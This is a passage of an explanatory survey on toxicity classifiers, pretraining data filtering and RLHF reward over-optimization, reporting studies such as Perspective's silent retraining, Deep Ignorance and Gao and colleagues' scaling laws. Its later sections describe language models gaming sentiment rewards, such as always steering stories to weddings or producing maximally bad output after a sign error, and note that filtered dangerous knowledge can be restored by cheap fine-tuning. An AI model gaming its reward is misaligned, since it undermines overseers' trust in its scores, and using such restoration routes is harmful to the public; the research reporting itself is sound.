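Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, often without announcing it. Wu and Resnick noticed that many comments suddenly scored much lower in May 2022. If they had used the uncorrected scores, they would have reported a drop in toxicity on Reddit, Twitter and YouTube in the same week, even though only the classifier had changed.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how such changes affected published results. It began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt for a language model to continue and the original ending. Perspective had scored the collection by September 2020, rating 21,744 prompts above 0.5, the threshold for "toxic".

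When Pozzobon and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective in February 2023, only 11,676 prompts scored above the threshold. Their paper describes this as a fall of 49 percent, though the earlier count and this one give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had gone the other way. The full sentences had originally been chosen so that 25,000 fell into each quarter of the scale, but by 2023 the top quarter held only 5,228.

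Even if a change to Perspective lowered every score by the same proportion, models could be compared fairly only if they were all scored with the same version. But benchmarks add new models over time and often keep the old results. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, gave each model the same 1,000 prompts and published the share of its continuations that Perspective rated as toxic. By April 2023 it had results for 37 models, some of them scored with earlier versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored continuations, the toxic share changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7 to 9.0 percent, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic.

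Changes in Perspective also distorted comparisons between methods for making language models less toxic. The published worst-case toxicity for one method, UDDIA, was 33.2 percent. This figure is the average, across prompts, of the highest score among 25 continuations. When the same texts were scored again a few months later, the result was 23.6 percent. A researcher who compared a new method with the published figure in 2023 could have reported an improvement of almost ten points that came entirely from the change in Perspective.

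Jigsaw had good reasons to retrain its model. People invent new slurs and coded expressions, and a frozen model would miss them. Jigsaw also needed new versions to reduce the scores of sentences like "I am a gay man". But it could have kept the old versions available under fixed names, so that researchers could repeat a measurement while moderators used the improved model. Pozzobon and colleagues asked Jigsaw to label versions and announce updates consistently. They also advised researchers to record the date of every score and to rescore older texts before comparing them with new ones.

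### When one tool labels, filters and grades

Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for research that used or studied Perspective and found 241 papers. In 83 of them, Perspective was one of the classifiers being tested. Another 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training text and 61 to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. In the 140 papers that used Perspective to measure, filter or evaluate, any mistake it made could become part of the result.

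The mistakes become harder to see when researchers use Perspective at several stages. They let it label the examples for a new classifier, for instance, and then use its scores to test that classifier. The table of 1,000 comments near the beginning shows what goes wrong. There, a filter flagged 80 of the 100 harmful comments and 40 harmless ones, which gave it an F1 of 0.73 against human judgment. Suppose that this filter supplies the "correct" answers for a test of two new classifiers:

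| | F1 by human judgment | F1 by the filter's labels |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the filter | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| A classifier that is always right | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The perfect classifier loses points for flagging the 20 harmful comments that the filter missed and for not flagging the 40 harmless ones that the filter flagged. A researcher who trusted the right-hand column would therefore choose the copy. Because the test counts every improvement on the filter as an error, training a model to score well on it would teach the model to repeat the filter's mistakes.

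Developers at Google and DeepMind scored language models' training text with Perspective and removed what it flagged, which also affects how well the resulting models handle the kinds of speech it flags too often. Researchers then used Perspective to grade language models on benchmarks such as RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts it had also sorted into toxic and non-toxic. DExperts, a method that steers a model away from toxic text, learned from comments that people had labeled for one of Jigsaw's public competitions, using the same guidelines as for Perspective's own training data, and Perspective then scored the steered model's output. If Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences in African American English, a model could improve its grade by avoiding the dialect, and the test would not reveal this.

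A second automatic scorer is a useful check only if it is independent of the first. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* found a correlation of 0.85 between Perspective's scores for tweets and those of Detoxify, an open-source classifier, and took this as a sign that different models broadly agree. But Detoxify's makers trained it on datasets from Jigsaw's public competitions, so the two share a definition of toxicity and probably many errors. Perspective's scores had a lower correlation, 0.72, with those of OpenAI's moderation service. Human labels from people outside Jigsaw's annotation scheme would be a better check, but they are much more expensive, which is why so many researchers used Perspective.

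### The closure

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that it is closing the service because AI capabilities have evolved and "there is now less demand for a standalone tool ...". It also says it is turning to new challenges and will not help users move to another service.

After that date, nobody will be able to rescore an old text or rerun a published analysis to check its result. To preserve some of this data, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They have also asked Jigsaw to publish the models for each language and the annotation guidelines. Without these, outsiders can measure how often Perspective flagged text in a dialect but can't tell whether the cause was the choice of comments, the instructions or the labelers.

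The replacements have some of the same faults. Detoxify tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intention, according to its own documentation. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name.

Hartmann and colleagues also warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its competitors. Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models and studies of their bias. After finding that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic, it held a public competition to reduce such errors. Companies with closed systems have published much less, so outsiders have had fewer ways to find those systems' mistakes.

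## What filtering out toxic text does to a language model

Developers usually remove toxic text before pretraining because they want a model that writes less of it. The audit of C4 and the tests of Perspective showed what such filters remove, but not how the filtering affects a model. To measure that, researchers have to train several models on differently filtered versions of the same text and compare them. Each training run is expensive, so most of these experiments used models much smaller than commercial ones.

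### Eight kinds of filter

Stranisci and Hardmeier, whose survey of 55 technical reports found that developers now disclose little about their filters, sorted the methods in those reports into eight kinds:

- using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and a collection of books (BERT);
- collecting pages from a chosen starting point, such as links that Reddit users upvoted at least three times (GPT-3);
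- keeping pages that resemble a high-quality collection (GPT-3 again, and Gopher);
- removing pages that a toxicity classifier flags (Qwen and OLMo);
- removing pages with word lists or other simple rules (T5);
- blocking listed web addresses (Falcon);
- asking people to choose websites or label examples (BLOOM and LaMDA);
- applying the company's own safety policy, often without giving details (Gemini).

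The reports on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2, mentioned no filter for toxic text. Developers of the earliest models, such as BERT, had not considered the problem. After Emily Bender and colleagues published an influential critique of large language models in 2021, several teams released their filters and data for others to study. Since then, most teams have focused on correcting a model's behavior after pretraining.

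Stranisci and Hardmeier also tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 web pages each, all from 2024. A program found the names of people in the text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, a public database. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
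|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

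All five word lists and toxicity classifiers removed the largest share of mentions from one of the two groups of women, though Perspective's differences between groups were tiny. Even the Shutterstock list, the harshest of the five, reduced women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5 percent to 21.2 percent. The losses were mainly in certain occupations. Among Western women, the filters most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, which many developers would want.

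The filters also differed in what they flagged as harmful. The Shutterstock list mostly matched sexual words, although the five most frequent included "dick", which is also a man's name. The Hatebase list, meant to find hate speech, often matched "slave" and "married to", so it could flag a history lesson or a biography. The profanity-check classifier flagged only 35.8 percent of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

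The two similarity filters removed more mentions of men, but they are poor at removing toxic text. The Wikipedia version removed 15 percent of all sentences but less than 10 percent of those that the other filters had flagged. The Reddit version removed 45 percent of all sentences but only 31 percent of the flagged ones, which increased the proportion of flagged sentences in the text by about a quarter.

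### Less toxic output and higher loss

For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 after removing pages whose Perspective toxicity score was above a chosen threshold. They then had each model continue each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times, and counted the prompts for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5.

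They also measured each model's loss, which shows how badly it predicts real text. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token of a text, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on, then

loss = −[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] / n

Lower loss is better. The last two columns show the loss on pages that Perspective scored below 0.1 and on pages it scored at 0.5 or more.

| Threshold | Pages kept | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Toxic output, other prompts | Loss, least toxic pages | Loss, most toxic pages |
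|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 0.87 | 0.44 | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 0.41 | 0.17 | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The filters made the models' output less toxic, and human raters agreed. The mildest filter achieved about half of the strictest one's improvement on toxic prompts and barely raised the loss on clean pages. The strictest filter harmed the model much more. It raised the loss on the most toxic pages by 0.9, so the model gave each token there, on average, about 41 percent of the probability that the unfiltered model did. The filtered model predicted C4 text about as poorly as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent.

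Some of this damage probably came from discarding so much ordinary text. Only about 0.6 percent of C4's pages scored 0.5 or more, the usual threshold for toxicity, so fewer than one in a hundred of the pages that the strictest filter removed counted as toxic.

Filtering also worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering raised the loss more for sentences about female actors. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering raised the loss on those sentences the most. The loss on tweets in African American English was already 5.53, compared with 4.77 for White-aligned English, and filtering widened that gap.

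These gaps may understate the problem, because loss is not very sensitive to missing topics. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that block a model's output. If such a filter lets through at least a share ε of any kind of text, it can raise the loss on a document of n tokens by at most

ln(1/ε) / n

If a filter blocked 99 percent of the passages mentioning female actors, the model would almost never write about them, but its loss on such passages of 100 tokens would rise by at most ln(100)/100, or 0.046 per token. A small gap in loss is therefore only weak evidence of fairness, although a large gap is good evidence of bias.

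Perspective's scores became less reliable as the models improved. Human raters found that most of the continuations it scored above 0.75 from the most strongly detoxified models were not toxic. Of the texts scoring above 0.5 from the model with the strictest training filter, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further could have meant teaching the model to avoid the word.

The results for dialect show a similar problem. When prompted with tweets, the strictly filtered model produced a continuation that Perspective rated toxic for 22 percent of those in African American English and 14 percent of those in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04, respectively, a difference well within the margin of error. They judged only 100 samples per group, so their scores can't rule out a small difference, but they don't support the one Perspective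 reported.

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern with other methods in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They tried four ways of making an already trained model, OpenAI's GPT-2, less toxic. The closest to a pretraining filter was further training on comments labeled harmless. The others used a classifier or a second model to steer or select the output. The researchers measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

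Xu and colleagues could adjust the strength of another steering method. Without it, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for African American English as for White-aligned English, and at the strongest settings it was almost 400 times as high. No pretraining filter has produced a gap close to that size. But crowdworkers found that all four methods made the model more likely to change the subject when the prompt was in African American English. Xu and colleagues blamed the labeled comments used by all four methods, which were skewed much like Perspective's.

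### Losing the ability to recognize toxicity

A model trained without toxic text may also be worse at detecting it, which matters because companies use language models as moderators. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), as part of a study of 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. They used a version of C4 without the blocklist and filtered it at several Perspective thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter that removed the *least* toxic pages. After pretraining, they trained every model on the same labeled examples of toxic text, so any differences had to come from pretraining.

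Removing more toxic text from the training data made the models write less toxic text, but it also made them worse at identifying it. The inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text instead, produced the best detector on every test. Later training on labeled examples did not make up for what the other models had missed.

The filters also affected tasks unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the average change in question-answering performance compared with a model trained on the whole dataset. A separate quality filter, which Google had used for its PaLM model, kept pages that resembled books, Wikipedia and a few selected websites.

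| Filter | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, threshold 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.7 |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5 |
| Quality, stricter | 73% | +1.2 |

Longpre and colleagues suggested that the toxicity filters might have hurt performance by leaving less text. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the stricter quality filter in the table removed slightly more text than the 0.5 toxicity filter and still improved the results. The toxicity filters probably also removed useful text. Pages with high toxicity scores were longer than average and scored higher for quality. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source the researchers examined, and they were also among the best written.

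The quality filters made the models' output more toxic, which fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's finding that such filters keep most of the flagged sentences. A developer who applies only a quality filter may therefore get a model that is more capable but also produces more toxic text.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

If a filtered model is worse at recognizing toxicity, it might also be harder to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 25 percent. They trained two models at each step to reduce the influence of chance.

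Their explanation concerns how a network stores concepts. Inside the network, a text becomes a long list of numbers, and researchers can often find a direction in the space of these lists that corresponds to a concept such as toxicity. A network has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with a length of 1, then Li and colleagues define its entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

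entanglement of i = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 (an invented figure) with the direction for medicine. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8 units away from medicine, so a strong correction would damage its medical answers. With an overlap of 0.2, the same push would move it only 2 units away from medicine.

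Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a tiny network that had to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. With 12 directions in four dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by √(8/44), or about 0.43, or more. The average entanglement was about 0.8. It was higher for a group of patterns that was rare in the training data, but fell toward the average of the others as the researchers added examples.

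Results from the larger models indirectly supported this. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activity of each attention head. The model trained with 25 percent 4chan text had more heads from which toxicity could be detected very accurately, although average accuracy rose by only about one percentage point. The researchers then shifted the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity while the models generated text. Models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text then produced less toxic output than the model trained on none, though larger amounts made the results worse again. Without the correction, every addition of 4chan text made the output more toxic.

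The benefit depends on someone applying the correction. Anyone who downloaded the uncorrected model would get a more toxic one, and Li and colleagues did not recommend using as much as 25 percent 4chan data. 4chan also differs from C4 in slang, subject and length of posts, so the improvement may not come only from 4chan's toxicity. But the result agrees with Longpre and colleagues' finding, and together they make a good case against removing every toxic page from the training data of a model that developers will train further.

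### Training against toxic text

Developers can also leave toxic text in the training data and teach the model not to reproduce it. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, estimated how much each training token increased a model's tendency to produce toxic text. They selected up to 2 percent of the tokens and trained the model to give them low probability:

training loss = −(sum of ln p over ordinary tokens) + (sum of ln p over selected tokens)

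Training lowers this number, so it raises the probability of ordinary tokens and reduces that of the selected ones.

They compared the method with two filters, one based on a list of banned words and the other on the classifier Detoxify. When a filter removed a text, they replaced it with clean text, so every model trained on the same amount of text. These are the results for a model with a billion parameters. The toxicity columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, first according to Detoxify and then according to a classifier built to find subtler toxicity, such as stereotypes.

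| Training | Toxic, by Detoxify | Toxic, by the other classifier | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.59 | 0.56 | 18.7 |
| Word list | 0.45 | 0.46 | 18.5 |
| Detoxify filter | 0.36 | 0.41 | 18.6 |
| Penalty on selected tokens | 0.07 | 0.23 | 22.2 |

The word list achieved about 60 percent of the classifier's improvement as measured by Detoxify, but this comparison favored the classifier because Detoxify was also used to select what to remove. By the other classifier's scores, the word list achieved about 70 percent of the improvement, even though stereotypes often contain no banned word. Web pages with banned words probably tend to contain other kinds of abuse too. A word list can therefore reduce toxicity, and Stranisci and Hardmeier's results suggest that its main drawback is the number of harmless sentences it removes.

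The penalty reduced toxicity far more than either filter, but it also raised perplexity on harmless text by almost a fifth. Coalson and colleagues think this increase would be smaller with more training data, since they trained each model on only a billion tokens. Their method still uses an automatic toxicity score to choose its examples, so it could penalize harmless uses of words that raise the score.

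### Whether large models need filters

Most of these experiments are on models with one or two billion parameters, and larger models may respond differently. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) argue that with enough computing power, it is best not to filter the data. They applied five common quality filters to 670 million tokens of raw web text, and the filters kept between 2.1 and 50.4 percent of it. They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times.

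The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions than on the raw text, however long the researchers trained it. From 330 million parameters upward, the models trained on the raw text eventually overtook all the others. A model with 330 million parameters even ended up better when the researchers added web pages with the words in random order. Such pages still show that "France" and "Paris" occur together.

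Mohri and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text, not how toxic their output was. Their result weakens the case for quality filters, but it does not show that a large model trained on raw text would be polite. It also applies only when computing power is plentiful compared with text. They estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their web archive, unfiltered, would become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 30 million times as many as each training run took in *Deep Ignorance*, which trained models of 6.9 billion parameters.

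### Filters for technical subjects

In *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers wanted to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons, and they used harmless facts from the same fields as a stand-in. Their filter begins with a word list. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on these subjects and checked whether each term was relevant by itself. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40 percent of its uses in their collection of biology papers came from these sensitive papers, which left 6,178 terms. About 92 percent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and stayed in the training data without further checks.

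The rest were either removed immediately or sent to a classifier that read the text and could restore them. The researchers tried different combinations in the main stage of pretraining and in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. They tested the models with multiple-choice questions, after removing those that other models could answer without reading the question. On the original test, always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent. In a second test, they scored each possible answer separately, so the model could not compare the choices. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either test.

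| Main stage | Final stage | Sensitive facts, multiple choice | Sensitive facts, separate answers | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The word list accounted for almost all of the reduction in sensitive knowledge. The classifier preserved some general ability but did not reduce that knowledge further on average. Applying the full filter increased the computation used in training by less than 1 percent.

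Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology and everything else. They removed parts of documents instead of whole ones. A small classifier marked medical tokens, and in the more effective version they replaced these with a special token. A document about a hospital's finances, for example, could lose its medical phrases and keep the rest.

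The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of about 30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, so larger models did not overcome the filter by making better use of the remaining text. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

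Filtering by token also made one kind of safety training easier. After the researchers trained the models to refuse health questions, the model trained without medical tokens refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. This seems to contradict the finding that removing toxic text makes a model worse at recognizing it. Rathi and Radford explain that a model can recognize medical text by its unfamiliar words. It can't recognize toxic text this way, because most of the words in an insult also occur in harmless sentences.

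### Why technical words are easier to filter

A subject such as virology has many terms that rarely occur elsewhere, and detailed writing about it almost always uses several of them. *Deep Ignorance* used a list of such terms to find about 98 percent of the sensitive documents in its test sets. But people can express cruelty and contempt in ordinary words, and the words most associated with them also occur in jokes, court reports and victims' complaints.

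The writer's attitude matters less when filtering out facts than when filtering out toxicity. An article that warns about a virus can teach a model the same biology as one that celebrates research on it, so a filter meant to remove that biology can remove both without distinguishing between them. A toxicity filter that removes a page condemning a slur along with a page using it makes a mistake, and the training data loses an example of someone objecting to the slur.

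Deep Ignorance suggests a further reason why filtering out toxic and generally harmful text has sometimes left models no harder to misuse, or even easier. A model can develop a tendency toward toxicity from many kinds of text, without any precise knowledge, but it has little chance of working out a specific laboratory finding if it never reads the few documents that contain it. This is still a hypothesis, because nobody has tested filters for harmful text and filters for specific knowledge on the same large models.

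But the difference is smaller than these results suggest. "Virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program, so Rathi and Radford used a classifier that reads the words on both sides of each token. The Deep Ignorance list has few ambiguous terms but still removes a lot of harmless text. Its precision was 58 percent on scientific papers and 44 percent when the test included ordinary web pages. In the final stage of training, the classifier cleared almost half of the documents the list had flagged. The list includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", a condition in which a baby's head is unusually small. The list alone would remove a parent's page about a child with microcephaly if the page contained one other listed term, much as C4 lost pages about infant care.

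Researchers have also held topic filters to an easier standard than toxicity filters. They count a topic filter as successful if the model is ignorant of the subject, whereas a model trained without toxic text is supposed to avoid insults and still recognize them. Rathi and Radford's filtered models did worse than their unfiltered one at finer distinctions within medicine, such as telling text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A model that had to discuss medicine safely, instead of refusing to, would probably have the same difficulty as a model that has to moderate comments.

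A model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* answered questions about sensitive biology well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. They resisted further training meant to restore the knowledge for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, far longer than models that developers had tried to correct after pretraining. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such training run costs about $50 if the attacker already has suitable text.

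Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. A public database records which proteins come from viruses, so the filtering did not require interpreting any words. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, became clearly worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good on others. They then trained it on the missing sequences, which restored the lost ability for $47 to $79 of computing time.

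## Positive sentiment and learned preference scores as training rewards

Developers can also use a score as a reward, which trains the model to write whatever scores well, including any kind of text that the score overrates. Yudkowsky's smiley-faces thought experiment illustrates this danger. In 2019, OpenAI researchers trained a language model with positive sentiment as its reward.

### Training GPT-2 to write happy stories

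Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 continue short book excerpts for 24 tokens each. They tried two rewards for positive sentiment. The first came from a classifier trained on Amazon product reviews. If the classifier gave a text a probability p of being positive, the reward was ln[p/(1 − p)], so a probability of 0.9 gave a reward of 2.2 and 0.99 gave 4.6.

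The second reward came from people. Labelers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. Their instructions told them to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a model that learns from people's preferences to score text and whose score then serves to train another model. If it gives the four continuations the scores r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, its estimate of the probability that a labeler will choose the first is

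e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, for example, the estimated chance that a labeler picks the first option is 61 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Researchers call the whole method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Training on human choices took surprisingly few labels. Labelers preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 comparisons to the original model's for 88 percent of the excerpts, and using 20,000 comparisons made no clear difference. They also preferred the model trained on human choices to the one trained with the Amazon classifier for 77 percent of the excerpts, probably because the classifier had learned how satisfied customers write, which differs from how happy fiction is written.

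Two labelers picked the same continuation only 38 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Even the researchers agreed among themselves only 62 percent of the time.

One excerpt begins with villagers terrified of a group of men and ends with three people walking up to the counter of a police station. The paper prints three continuations by the model trained on human choices, and a police officer smiles in all of them.

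### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Neither sentiment reward checks whether a text makes sense. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model, a copy of GPT-2 that they had trained further on books. If ρ is the probability that the original model gives to a continuation, and π the probability that the model in training gives to it, the total reward is

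R = r − β × ln(π/ρ)

where r is the sentiment score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the new model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a certain continuation. The penalty is then 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46, so the change pays off only if the continuation's sentiment score is at least that much better than the alternatives.

The average of ln(π/ρ) over the new model's own texts is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the original. For the sentiment task, the researchers adjusted β during training to keep the KL near 10. Spread over 24 tokens, a KL of 10 means the new model gave each token it wrote, on average, about 1.5 times the probability the original would have given it.

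Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model with the Amazon classifier and no penalty. For a prompt about a woman who would always love a man for what he had given her, two of the model's continuations began "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" and went on to "Love this ride". The classifier scored this nonsense highly. They wrote that the penalty was part of the task's definition, because they asked people to judge only the style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

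### The sign error

During one training run, a mistake in the code reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing a reward would usually produce incoherent text, the paper explains, but the same mistake also reversed the sign of the penalty. The most natural reading is that the two reversals canceled out for the penalty. Reversing the whole of R gives

−r + β × ln(π/ρ)

which rewards unhappy text and also rewards drifting away from normal language. With the sign of the penalty reversed as well, the total becomes

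−r − β × ln(π/ρ)

The model was now learning to write text with the worst possible score while staying close to ordinary English. Labelers had been instructed to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when it was continuing an innocent excerpt. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which would have let any labeler stop the training.

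Ziegler and colleagues found it remarkable that the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The output was fluent because the penalty keeps a model close to ordinary language whether the reward favors good or bad text. The reward model had also learned accurately what the labelers most disliked, so its ranking of texts from best to worst could be used to find the worst.

### The model that wrote about weddings

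While Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, researchers there accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Whatever the prompt, its stories ended up at a wedding party. The plot usually led there in a reasonable way, but at least once the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

In a later forum discussion, a commenter suggested that the sentiment predictor was weak and probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events, which would make a wedding the highest-scoring continuation for every story. The commenter contrasted this with models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Unlike the sentiment score, their reward depends on how well a text answers the user's request, so the best answer changes with the request.

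Arithmetic shows how suddenly this can happen. For a given β, the model that earns the highest total reward gives each continuation a probability proportional to

ρ × e^(r/β)

Suppose the original model puts a wedding in 1 of every 1,000 stories, and a story with a wedding scores 3 points more than any other (both figures are invented). If β is 1, the weight of wedding stories is multiplied by e³, or about 20, and weddings occur in 2 percent of stories. If β is 0.3, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and they occur in 96 percent.

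The reward did not discourage repetition, because the predictor scored each story separately. A reader might enjoy the first wedding story and be tired of them by the tenth, but the tenth received as high a reward as the first.

The wedding stories were readable, unlike the text from the model without a penalty, so the failure was harder to notice. Someone who read only one story would have seen a pleasant and plausible ending, and would have had to compare several to see the problem.

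### Goodhart's law and over-optimization

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control something. A later, better-known wording of Goodhart's law is, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In ordinary fiction, stories with weddings may well tend to have happy readers. But once a model could raise its score by adding weddings, a high score was no longer evidence that a story would make anyone happy.

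Researchers use the term over-optimization for training that at first improves both the score and what the score is meant to measure, and then improves only the score. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The wedding model did well on new examples, since it could get a high sentiment score for any prompt.

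Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured when the second phase begins. This would normally take a very large number of human ratings, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of texts. They then optimized texts for a small model's score and scored the results with the large model.

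The simplest way to optimize is to write n answers and keep the one with the highest score, which is known as best-of-n sampling. Its KL is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

If d is the square root of the KL, the large model's score closely followed

true score = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model (this β has nothing to do with the penalty above). The first term describes the real improvement, and the second describes the damage, which grows faster. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the formula gives these results:

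| Answers to choose from | KL | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The best number of answers to sample here is about 1,400. Sampling more produces worse text, although the small model's score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they found a similar formula, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d.

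Random error in the score explains only part of this. If a score is the true value plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is real. The true value would therefore keep rising with the score. Since it eventually fell, the small models must have been making systematic mistakes that the optimization found.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely did better than chance. A stronger penalty for drifting had about the same effect as stopping the training earlier and did not give a better true score at the same KL, though Gao and colleagues warned that this could depend on their settings. The main limit of the experiment is that its "true" score also came from a model. It shows how far training can raise one model's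 score before another's starts to fall, which may happen earlier or later than people would object.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train a language model directly on the preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that these methods over-optimize too. The results, judged by GPT-4, closely fit Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning. Correcting for the length of answers didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

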